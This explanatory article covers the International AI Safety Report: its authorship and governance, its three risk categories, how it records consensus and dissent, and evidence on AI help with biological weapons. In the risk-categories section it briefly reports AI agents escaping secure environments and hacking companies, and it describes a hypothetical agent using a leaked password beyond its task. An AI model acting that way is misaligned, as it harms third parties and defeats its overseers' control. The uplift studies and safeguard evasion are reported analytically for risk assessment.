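# The International AI Safety Report and how far countries agree on the risks of AI

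## How the report is made and what its three risk categories mean

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, what harm they may cause, and what methods exist to reduce that harm. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots and coding agents that run on large language models, but not a program that only plays chess. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the report. About thirty governments, including China's, have each nominated an expert to comment on the drafts, as have the European Union (EU), the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The report makes no policy recommendations.

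The International AI Safety Report is one of the few texts on AI risk that nominees of rival governments have reviewed before publication. How far it shows that their countries agree depends on who writes the text, who only comments on it, and what "consensus" means in each case.

### The commission from Bletchley Park

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In its chair's statement, the government recorded that participants agreed on the urgency of a "shared international consensus" about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, a common name for the most advanced general-purpose models. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to support an independent report, but they did not promise to accept its findings. The UK, as host, asked Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *'State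 of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out the terms of the commission. Bengio's team would summarise the best existing research instead of producing new findings, identify where more research was needed, and avoid policy and regulatory advice.

Five publications have followed. An interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 for a second summit, in Seoul, and listed 75 experts as contributors. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 and listed 96. Both totals include government nominees as well as the writers and their advisers.

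AI had already advanced beyond what the first full report covered by the time it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI shared early test results from a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to keep in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. In 2025 the team began to issue short supplements called Key Updates because one report a year could not keep up with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The first Key Update, on new capabilities and their implications for risk, dates from 15 October 2025, and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, from 25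 November, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025).

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the second full report, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It reports over 100 contributing experts. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it is narrower than the previous edition. No further edition or update had appeared by early December 2026.

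### Who does what

The division of labour comes from rules that the UK government published in February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The rules give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, who joins the writing group, and the wording of the final text. Officials wrote them for the interim report and the first full report, but the roles in the second report are much the same.

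Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team for that edition of over 30 people, working under the Chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French institute Inria. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they know. The team then assembles a single draft and sends it to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society organisations. The writers adopt the comments they find appropriate.

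The Chair picks prominent researchers as senior advisers. For the 2026 report, they included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI may escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such forecasts. Because both men advised on it, the report is unlikely to have overlooked the main objections to either position.

Governments choose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, whose backgrounds vary widely. For the first full report, China nominated Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Canada its chief science adviser, Japan a Sony executive, and the United States an official of its Commerce Department. The printed list of members doesn't show whether someone commenting on a draft is giving a ministry's position, as an official might, or a personal view, as a professor might. Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice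 during the making of each report. It advises on the report but does not write or approve it. In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) described the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

The second report's abstract lists panel nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Its introduction counts the nations and organisations together as "over 30 countries and international organisations". The January 2025 panel had 30 nations, including the United States, which is no longer represented.

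The secretariat recruits writers for the Chair to approve, convenes the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Most of its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, and a few work at Mila, the Quebec research institute with which Bengio has long worked. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page said Britain would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settled on a long-term international home.

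Under the rules, governments and companies could argue for changes, but neither had a veto over the Chair. On the same page the officials also stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", which is too strong if taken literally. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the government nominees for shaping its scope at the start and for comments that had "broadened and strengthened" it. The AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft.

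### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Every edition sorts risks into the same three categories by the cause of the harm. Malicious use covers harm that someone deliberately causes with AI. Malfunctions are cases in which AI causes unintended harm, from a false answer to a loss of control. Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy, and can arise even when each system does what its owner wants. In the first full report, Bengio divided thirteen risks among the three categories.

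| Category | Source of the harm | Risks in the January 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | A person's intent | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | A failure that nobody intended | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Wide deployment | Labour market risks; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; risks to the environment; risks to privacy; copyright infringement |

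To see how the sorting works, suppose a criminal tells an AI agent, a system that can plan and act on a computer with little supervision, to break into a company's network and copy its customer records, and the agent does so. This is malicious use, under cyber offence. The obvious remedies address people's misuse of AI: keeping criminals away from capable models, training models to refuse such requests, and catching the culprits.

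Now suppose that nobody asked for a break-in. An analyst at another firm asks an agent to compile figures on a market. The agent finds some of the figures behind a login page, comes across a leaked password, and uses it. The company loses the same records, but this is a malfunction, because no criminal was involved and the fault lies in how the agent pursued its task. Such cases have already occurred. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

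In a third version, hundreds of firms use the same model to guard their networks, and a blind spot in the model leaves them all unprotected on the same day. A firm that lost its protection alone could have switched to another product or borrowed help from other firms, but here the other firms have lost theirs too. The report lists this among the systemic risks, under the heading "single points of failure". The remedy concerns how many suppliers the market has and how much firms depend on any one of them.

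More realistic cases are harder to classify. The criminal's agent may also break into a supplier that the criminal never told it to attack, so that one operation contains both a crime and a malfunction. The analyst may have told the agent to get the figures "whatever it takes", and would then be partly to blame for the break-in without having intended it. A break-in that nobody asked for is closer to a reliability problem if the analyst can switch the agent off, and it becomes loss of control only when nobody can see a way to stop the agent.

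The third version is awkward for a different reason, which is that it doesn't specify what caused the failure. A faulty update might have opened the blind spot, or a gang might have found it with its own AI tool. Every trigger is either intentional or unintentional, while "systemic" describes how far the damage spreads and why. A single incident can therefore belong under malicious use or malfunctions and also be a systemic risk. Several other entries in the table also fit more than one category. Bias is listed as a malfunction, but if most employers screen applicants with the same biased model, the people it rejects have nowhere else to apply, and the harm is systemic. Privacy is listed as a systemic risk, but a model that reveals someone's address has malfunctioned, and a stalker who uses AI to find the address is using it maliciously.

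The interim report seems to acknowledge this difficulty, since it separates a group of technical and societal "cross-cutting risk factors" from the three categories. The categories are therefore best read as a way of arranging chapters. A risk's category says little about how likely or severe it is.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. There it means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Its developer then has extra duties,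 including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risks including chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that escape human control, all of which the International AI Safety Report classes as malicious use or malfunctions. The preamble's examples do not include job losses, which come first in the report's own list of systemic risks.

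The Act defines systemic risk by the power of the model, while the report sorts risks by how harm arises. In the break-ins, both the criminal's agent and the analyst's could present a systemic risk under the Act if the danger comes from the hacking ability of a very advanced model. Hundreds of firms failing together because they all bought the same modest, older model would probably not count as one, however great the damage.

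### Three things that "consensus" can mean

The participants in the Bletchley Park summit wanted an international consensus. The 2024 rules use "consensus" in two other senses without marking the change, so it helps to give each sense its own name.

Panel agreement means that no nominated member of the Expert Advisory Panel has asked for an objection to be printed. Under the rules, the Chair and the secretariat must seek consensus, but a member who still disagrees may record a differing view in the report. Silence is weak evidence of conviction, because a member may have thought the point too small to fight over or lacked time to read a long draft closely. Members can also accept the same wording while holding very different views. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that researchers debate how likely AI is to cause large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or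 biological attacks, or a loss of control. Both a member who thinks loss of control is a fantasy and one who expects it within ten years can accept that sentence.

Expert agreement means that most researchers who study a question accept the same answer. The UK government's rules require the writers to state clearly where experts agree, and to explain where and why they don't. The contributors to the interim report and to the first full report wrote, in nearly the same words, that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the interim report, some experts consider a slowdown in progress by far the most likely course, while others think extremely rapid advances are possible or likely. The writers attributed much of the disagreement about risk to different expectations about how fast capabilities will grow, what society will do to limit the dangers, and whether those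 steps will work. More laboratory evidence about today's models would settle only part of that disagreement. The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, and governments appoint the panel, so agreement among the contributors is informed opinion rather than a survey of the field.

A government endorses the report by backing it publicly, and nominating an expert does not count. Each edition has a disclaimer at the front that the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported its development, although the 2026 version softens this to "does not necessarily represent". The clearest endorsements are the ministers' forewords. A British minister has signed one in every full or interim edition, alongside a minister from the country hosting the next summit (South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026). Even these forewords endorse the project more than particular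 findings. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, used part of his to call for fair access to computing power and data, a priority of his own government.

Publicity for the report has tended to blur the difference between nominating panel members and endorsing the report. The UK government's press release for the interim report described the research as "supported by over 30 nations". The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), called the second report "backed by" the panel, which is stronger than "technical feedback only" suggests. The members' duties add to the confusion. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on panel membership, they are to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, which looks more like advocacy than review.

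Each kind of consensus can exist without the others. Researchers may nearly all agree on a point that one government's nominee objects to, and a minister may praise a report whose authors disagree on its central questions. A government can also withdraw while its country's scientists stay. The 2026 panel has no American nominee, but researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write that year's report.

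## How the report records agreement and disagreement

The interim report of May 2024 is the only edition so far with a page set aside for objections from the Expert Advisory Panel, so it best shows how the rules on agreement work in practice.

### From a draft to a printed objection

The UK government's 2024 rules treat disagreement among researchers separately from disagreement on the panel. Paragraph 8 covers researchers. The writers must report where experts agree and why they differ, and present the debate objectively.

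Under paragraphs 31 to 33, if the panel does not reach consensus in its meetings, the Chair decides the substance of the dispute. The members then receive a near-final text, and any who still disagree may have their objection printed as a footnote or in an appendix.

By that stage the Chair has already made the final decision under paragraph 17, so a differing view is published alongside the text without changing it. A member cannot delay publication or demand softer wording in exchange for consent, as a delegate with a veto could. However, the Chair cannot prevent the objection from being published.

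The ban on policy recommendations, in paragraph 11, makes agreement easier, because governments that want different laws can still accept the same description of a risk. In the interim report Bengio and the other contributors mostly kept to the rule, and in the introduction they leave policymakers to judge how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. They come closer to advice in the conclusion, where they invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious threat can justify action before there is proof. From this they conclude that there is an "urgent need" to broker consensus and to put resources into addressing the risks. In the first full report Bengio dropped the precautionary principle but kept the "urgent need", this time to work towards international agreement. Neither statement tells a government which law to pass, but a reader who thinks the risks are exaggerated would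 not call the need urgent.

### Ireland's two objections

The interim report's "Differing views" page has two entries, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder.

In the first, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". Seoighe accepted that the text describes the future of AI as undecided, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook "no matter what steps are taken", and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

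The second entry is Seoighe's request that future editions assess how generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. Seoighe also wanted them to cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce such risks, and to explain how assessments of human and fundamental rights can help before anyone builds or deploys a system. Seoighe called the lack of material on rights assessments a "significant omission".

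Neither entry disputes a statement of fact. Both concern emphasis and coverage.

Later editions partly addressed the complaint about tone. The first full report said that "AI does not happen to us", warned that uncertainty about the future "can evoke fatalism", and added that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. It also kept the interim report's list of worst outcomes almost word for word: large-scale unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism, and humanity losing control of AI systems. The 2026 edition included a paragraph on benefits in the executive summary and a new section on how societies can absorb and recover from AI-related shocks. The new section at least implies that preparation is worthwhile.

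The request for wider coverage had less success. The first full report has a section on the manipulation of public opinion, as the interim report did, but neither full report has a section on education or fundamental-rights assessments. The 2026 edition moved further from what Seoighe wanted. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as separate topics, and left broader concerns such as human rights and fairness to other assessments, including the UN scientific panel's. They did add a section on human autonomy, covering people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. They also observed that a few jurisdictions are turning voluntary safety practices into legal duties, but did not set out to compare regulatory approaches. The ban on recommendations may partly explain why, since even a purely descriptive chapter on which laws reduce which risks would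 be hard to write without seeming to rank the laws.

It is also unclear whether Seoighe's objections caused any of the changes. In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio had already promised more coverage of the environment and unequal global access to AI, and had invited companies and civil society groups to send evidence. The pressure for a different tone could have come from many people.

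### What the other members' silence shows

Of the panel's 32 members in May 2024, 31 recorded no dissent in the interim report. Seoighe was still on the panel for the first full report, but its table of contents lists no page of differing views, and the list of acronyms directly follows the conclusion. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such page either. The rules also allow objections in footnotes, but the footnotes in the opening pages of both editions only define terms, explain the scope, or direct readers to Bengio's late note on OpenAI's model o3. Any printed objection would have to appear later in the text.

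For the first two editions, a member's silence is evidence about their views, because the rules entitled every member to see a near-final text and to object in print. Seoighe objected twice and kept a seat on the panel, so the right was usable in practice and carried no obvious penalty. No other member, including the American and Chinese nominees, seems to have felt strongly enough about the interim report to insist on a public objection.

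Members may have disagreed with parts of the report without recording an objection. The printed objections are only those that remained after revision, since a member whose objection succeeded had no reason to print it. A civil servant may also hesitate to sign an objection that readers would take for a government's position. Time was also short. Bengio described the interim report as the product of "extremely rapid collaboration".

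The report's wording probably does more than any of these factors to explain why it prints so few objections. Where experts disagreed, the report usually gives both positions ("some experts think this, while others think that"), so neither side needed a footnote to record its view. This may be why the only printed objections are about tone and coverage, which the report could not settle by including another opinion.

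The lack of recorded dissent in the 2026 edition is weaker evidence of agreement than in earlier editions, because the panel may not have had the right to a printed objection. Paragraph 15 of the rules limits the procedures to the first two publications, and paragraph 14 calls for a review before any more appear. The UK government's web page about the rules, last updated in July 2025, still stated that dissenting views "can be noted in the report". But when Bengio and colleagues described how they made the 2026 edition, they wrote only that they considered reviewers' feedback and used it where appropriate. They did not mention any such right, and the panel's role was "technical feedback only".

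### Why the experts disagree

Bengio and the other contributors traced much of the disagreement about risk to different expectations about how fast AI will progress, how society will respond and how well that response will work. People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about these things.

Two security researchers might agree, from the same test results, that a certain model can find simple flaws in software but cannot carry out a sophisticated attack alone. One expects the next few models to be slightly better, and software companies to fix flaws faster with fixes that hold. The other expects a large jump in ability, slow companies, and attackers who get around each fix. Their estimates of the damage over the next five years will be far apart, even though they agree on the published results.

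Past trends are some guide to the speed of AI progress, and researchers can test whether a safeguard works. Predicting what society will do mostly means forecasting politics and markets. The interim report acknowledges that the pace of AI depends partly on regulation, but deliberately does not discuss how regulation might change it. The first full report also deliberately omits this discussion. This neutrality lets many governments accept the text, but it also leaves out one of the reasons experts disagree.

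### The dispute over the pace of progress

Of the three expectations, the interim report covered the speed of progress by far the most fully. Some experts expected a slowdown, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible. The report linked this disagreement to the key question of whether "scaling" would be enough. Scaling means training models with ever more computing power and data while refining existing methods.

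In recent years, developers had each year used about four times as much computing power and 2.5 times as much data to train the leading models, while their training methods became 1.5 to 3 times as efficient. The contributors projected that if these trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023, with methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Together, these gains would be equivalent to 120 to 2,000 times as much computing power at 2023 efficiency. The contributors also noted that shortages of training text, electricity or chips could break the trend, and that a new chip factory takes three to five years to build.

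Researchers who expected fast progress relied on scaling laws, the observed patterns in which a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text falls predictably as developers add computing power and data. Scores on broad tests had risen at the same time. These researchers judged that the gains reflected real advances in understanding and reasoning, and that much more computing power, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could bring AI to a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks.

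The sceptics looked at the same record and thought that systems based on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, lacked causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to abstract from a few examples, and a flexible internal model of the world. In their view, more scaling would not supply these abilities without conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare, hard to predict, and might be many years away.

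Scaling laws don't settle the disagreement between the two camps. They are not guaranteed to hold for models much larger than those already tested, and they predict average performance better than particular skills. Some skills have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which makes dangerous ones hard to foresee, but the suddenness may come from how tests are scored. Suppose a test asks for sums with ten-digit answers and gives credit only when all ten digits are right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, and its errors are independent, it will answer about one question in a thousand correctly. At 90% per digit it will answer 35% correctly, and at 99%, about 90%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore produce a sudden rise in the test score. The interim report cites research in which some apparently sudden skills turned out to be more gradual under finer measures,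 so the experts' disagreement was partly about how to measure skills.

A result from the model o3 soon weakened the sceptics' case. In the note on o3 that he added to the first full report, Bengio wrote that the model had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". Abstraction was one of the abilities that the sceptics had found missing. The result showed that informed people, including the Chair, could be wrong about near-term limits. It did not show that bigger training runs alone would have been enough, because o3 also benefited from "inference scaling", which means giving a trained model more computing power to work on each problem.

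In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues tried to make the disagreement more precise by citing a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median answer from experts in AI forecasting was 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, put it at 8%, but their estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Most of the gap between the two groups disappears under that assumption. A pilot study deserves limited weight, but its figures describe the disagreement more clearly than a phrase like "some experts" does.

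The same edition includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD. In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems can do tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable. In the second, progress slows, and they become useful assistants. In the third, progress continues at recent rates, and they can complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates, and they match or surpass people at cognitive work. The OECD judged all four plausible based on evidence from before December 2025, and the report attaches no probabilities to them. The abilities AI has gained during 2026 already count against the first scenario. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that most experts expect AI to continue to improve. Experts therefore largely agree on the direction of progress, but not on its speed.

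### Agreement on what to find out

In the first full report, Bengio and the other contributors found "broad consensus" among researchers on something more modest, a list of questions on which advances would be helpful:

- How rapidly will capabilities advance, and how can researchers measure that progress reliably?
- What are sensible risk thresholds, beyond which developers or governments should take protective measures?
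- How can policymakers best get information about AI that bears on public safety?
- How can researchers, companies and governments reliably assess the risks of developing and deploying AI?
- How do the models work internally?
- How can developers design AI that behaves reliably?

This is agreement about what to study. The experts disagree most visibly about the first question on the list, so two people can endorse it while expecting opposite answers. Endorsing the whole list still suggests some concern about AI's risks, because anyone who was sure that AI posed no serious danger would see little use in risk thresholds.

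Research alone cannot answer every question in the report. A "sensible" threshold depends on how much danger a society will accept for the benefits of AI, and what policymakers can learn from companies depends partly on what the law requires them to disclose. Scientists can inform both decisions, but governments with different priorities could read the same studies and reasonably choose differently.

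In the early editions, experts agreed much more about the recent past and the gaps in their own knowledge than about what would come next. In 2024 the contributors reported a scientific consensus that AI had progressed rapidly on many tasks over the previous five years. In January 2025 they reported broad agreement that learning how models reach their outputs should be a priority and that the AI of the time was not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but opinions about the next several years varied greatly.

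### The comparison with climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reviews climate research for governments, records agreement differently. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* (2024), a press release published with the rules, described them as inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as the IPCC. But the rules omit two of the IPCC's best-known practices.

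Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the scientists present to defend its accuracy. Delegates can press for weaker sentences and often have to be persuaded to agree, but once they have approved the summary, their governments cannot easily dismiss it. The International AI Safety Report has no such approval step. In the press release, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules give their nominees an advisory role and leave the wording to him.

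The IPCC also has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. Its authors rate how much evidence supports a finding and how far experts agree on it, then combine these ratings into a confidence level from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use terms with set meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66%. The AI report has no such scale, so "some experts" might mean a handful of people or nearly half the field. Readers also cannot easily tell whether experts disagree because evidence is scarce or because they interpret plentiful evidence differently, as they do with scaling.

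Bengio acknowledged part of this problem in the interim report, writing that the next edition should in some cases be more explicit about how compelling particular studies are. In the reference lists, an asterisk marks work published by an AI company and preprints with at least half their authors from AI companies. Readers can use it to spot a possible conflict of interest, but not weak evidence. There is a case for not using a formal confidence scale. The rules allow sources without peer review and some of the literature is only months old, so a grade of "medium confidence" could make thin evidence look more settled than it is.

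Other designs fall between the two procedures. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed one at Oxford, in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, while UN members were still negotiating over a panel. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, would write an annual report that includes every credible position. A council of 40 elected member states would then review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The council would aim to approve the final report by consensus, but could approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. In August 2025, the General Assembly instead set up a scientific panel of 40 experts.

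| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC summary for policymakers | Proposal by Morse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the wording | The Chair | Governments, by consensus, with scientists present | Experts, unless two-thirds of the council vote for a change |
| What a lone dissenter can do | Have an objection printed, under the 2024 rules | Hold out for different wording | Add a footnote |
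| Time between main reports | About a year | Several years | One year, with working-group reports in between |

The Chair's authority speeds up the AI report. Bengio, the Chair, could add his note on o3 after the writers had finished. Under line-by-line approval, he would have needed the governments' consent to put such a warning in the summary. His authority also protects the writers, because no ministry can remove a finding that embarrasses it or its companies.

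The report carries less political weight because no government has accepted any particular sentence, so a government can ignore the findings without contradicting itself. The Chair alone makes the final decision, which gives a government that distrusts the Chair a ready excuse to discount the whole text. The IPCC's summaries bind governments more closely to the findings, but the approval process gives each delegation some power over the wording and takes time, which would be a serious handicap in a field where a report can be out of date by the time it appears.

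Morse and colleagues argued that some political involvement is worthwhile because support from member states would bring a report more publicity and more influence on policy. Their voting rule limits the damage any one state could do. With 40 states on the council, an amendment needs 27 votes, so 14 states can keep a sentence that the others want to change. However, if consensus fails, approving the report also takes 27 votes, so the same 14 could threaten to block it to gain leverage over the text.

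The proposal is weakest where the most powerful countries disagree with the majority. Morse and colleagues wanted a norm that the leading AI countries always sit on the council, because leaving them out would undermine the panel's credibility. But even with the United States and China on the council, it could approve a report over the objections of either. The outvoted government could then treat its footnote much as states treat a reservation to a treaty, as a reason not to be bound by the passage it rejected.

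## Biological weapons and cyberattacks

With each edition, the International AI Safety Report has expressed more confidence that AI can help people make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks, the two most serious forms of malicious use it covers. It still expresses almost as much uncertainty as before about how much harm will follow. The sections on these subjects in the January 2025 and February 2026 editions contain no differing view, so the American and Chinese nominees both let the 2025 wording stand.

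### The claim about biological and chemical weapons

| Edition | Stated as established | Stated as disputed or unknown | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI has growing abilities in biology but poses no clear current threat | Whether AI helps more than the internet does, especially with hands-on laboratory work | A few studies with mixed results, none of them on laboratory work |
| January 2025 | AI lowers some barriers for both novices and experts | How useful it is to novices in practice; its effect on real weapons development | OpenAI's tests of its model o1; tests of biological design tools |
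| February 2026 | AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | How far materials and practical skill still hold attackers back | A virology test; a developer's trial with stand-in tasks; companies' own risk assessments |

The interim report did not assess chemical weapons because its contributors found too little scientific work on them. Later editions cover them, but Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that chemical risks still receive less testing than biological ones.

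Much of the change between the first two editions came from o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Earlier models had not significantly improved on the weapons plans that people could put together from the internet. In the OpenAI tests that Bengio reported, evaluators rated o1's plans above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. It raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium" but kept its rating for cyberattacks at "low".

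The new rating did not cover o1's usefulness to novices, which OpenAI did not assess. The evaluators compared written documents, and nobody had yet published a test of whether a beginner could follow such instructions in a laboratory. The model also left out crucial safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, so a novice who relied on it might have had an accident before finishing the work.

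### Why companies added safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the companies' concern shifted to novices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards, such as filters on users' requests and the models' answers. Each company has a framework that sets capability thresholds and calls for more protection when a model may have reached one.

OpenAI said it treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that they had reached that level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning under its framework.

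"Could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "found". It depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model, because a company with poor tests can rule out very little. The decisions are still some evidence of risk, because filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists, so companies have commercial reasons to avoid them. A sceptic could answer that warning the public about a model's power also advertises it.

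The filters on chatbots do not cover the specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and other molecules. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone can download and alter them. A separate survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### Trials with novices

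The most direct test of whether AI helps novices is to give it to some of them and compare their results with those of others who have only the internet. Researchers call the difference "uplift". For legal and safety reasons, they usually measure it on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

Two early studies, by OpenAI and the American research organisation RAND, found either no uplift or a small amount that was generally not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues warned that these studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and that the models they tested were soon out of date. But a later trial by Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

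Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, too late for that year's edition, and at first sight they contradict each other.

The first study took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and working without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program but were new to biology, worked either with AI or without it throughout.

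Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with an expert score for comparison, novices with AI beat experts without it. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

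The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to fund the study, so it is probably the trial that Bengio's team described as still unreported.

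Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so this result cannot show whether AI helped. The smaller steps were more informative, and people with AI were more likely to succeed at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. For example, 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, though the data were compatible with anything from reducing that chance by a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6.

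The trial's result was so imprecise because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The findings of the two studies can both be true. In the computer study, a model could supply the answer, whereas in the laboratory study it could explain a procedure but the participant had to carry it out and notice when something looked wrong. Both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos show good technique. Novices also lacked the knowledge to spot a model's mistakes, and the models made many on one of the hardest tasks.

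Both studies used models from mid-2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are much stronger. The laboratory result is therefore weak evidence of how much AI could help a novice at most today. It is better evidence that high scores on written tests can exaggerate what novices can do in the laboratory.

### How much materials and skill still hold attackers back

Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think that equipment, regulated materials and complicated procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. State weapons programmes provide some support for this view, since some failed at mass production or delivery despite having a government's resources. The laboratory trial also supports it, since 144 of the 153 participants failed to finish the core tasks even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials.

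Other experts think AI is already lowering these barriers. Models can now supply some of the practical knowledge that people used to gain only by working in a laboratory. In one study, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Models can also give advice by video while someone works. An attacker might also keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

The two sides often have different attackers in mind. A trained biologist already has the manual skill that a novice lacks, and may gain more from an AI that fills gaps in specialist knowledge. A trial with undergraduates cannot measure this gain. The 2026 edition describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or creates new attackers.

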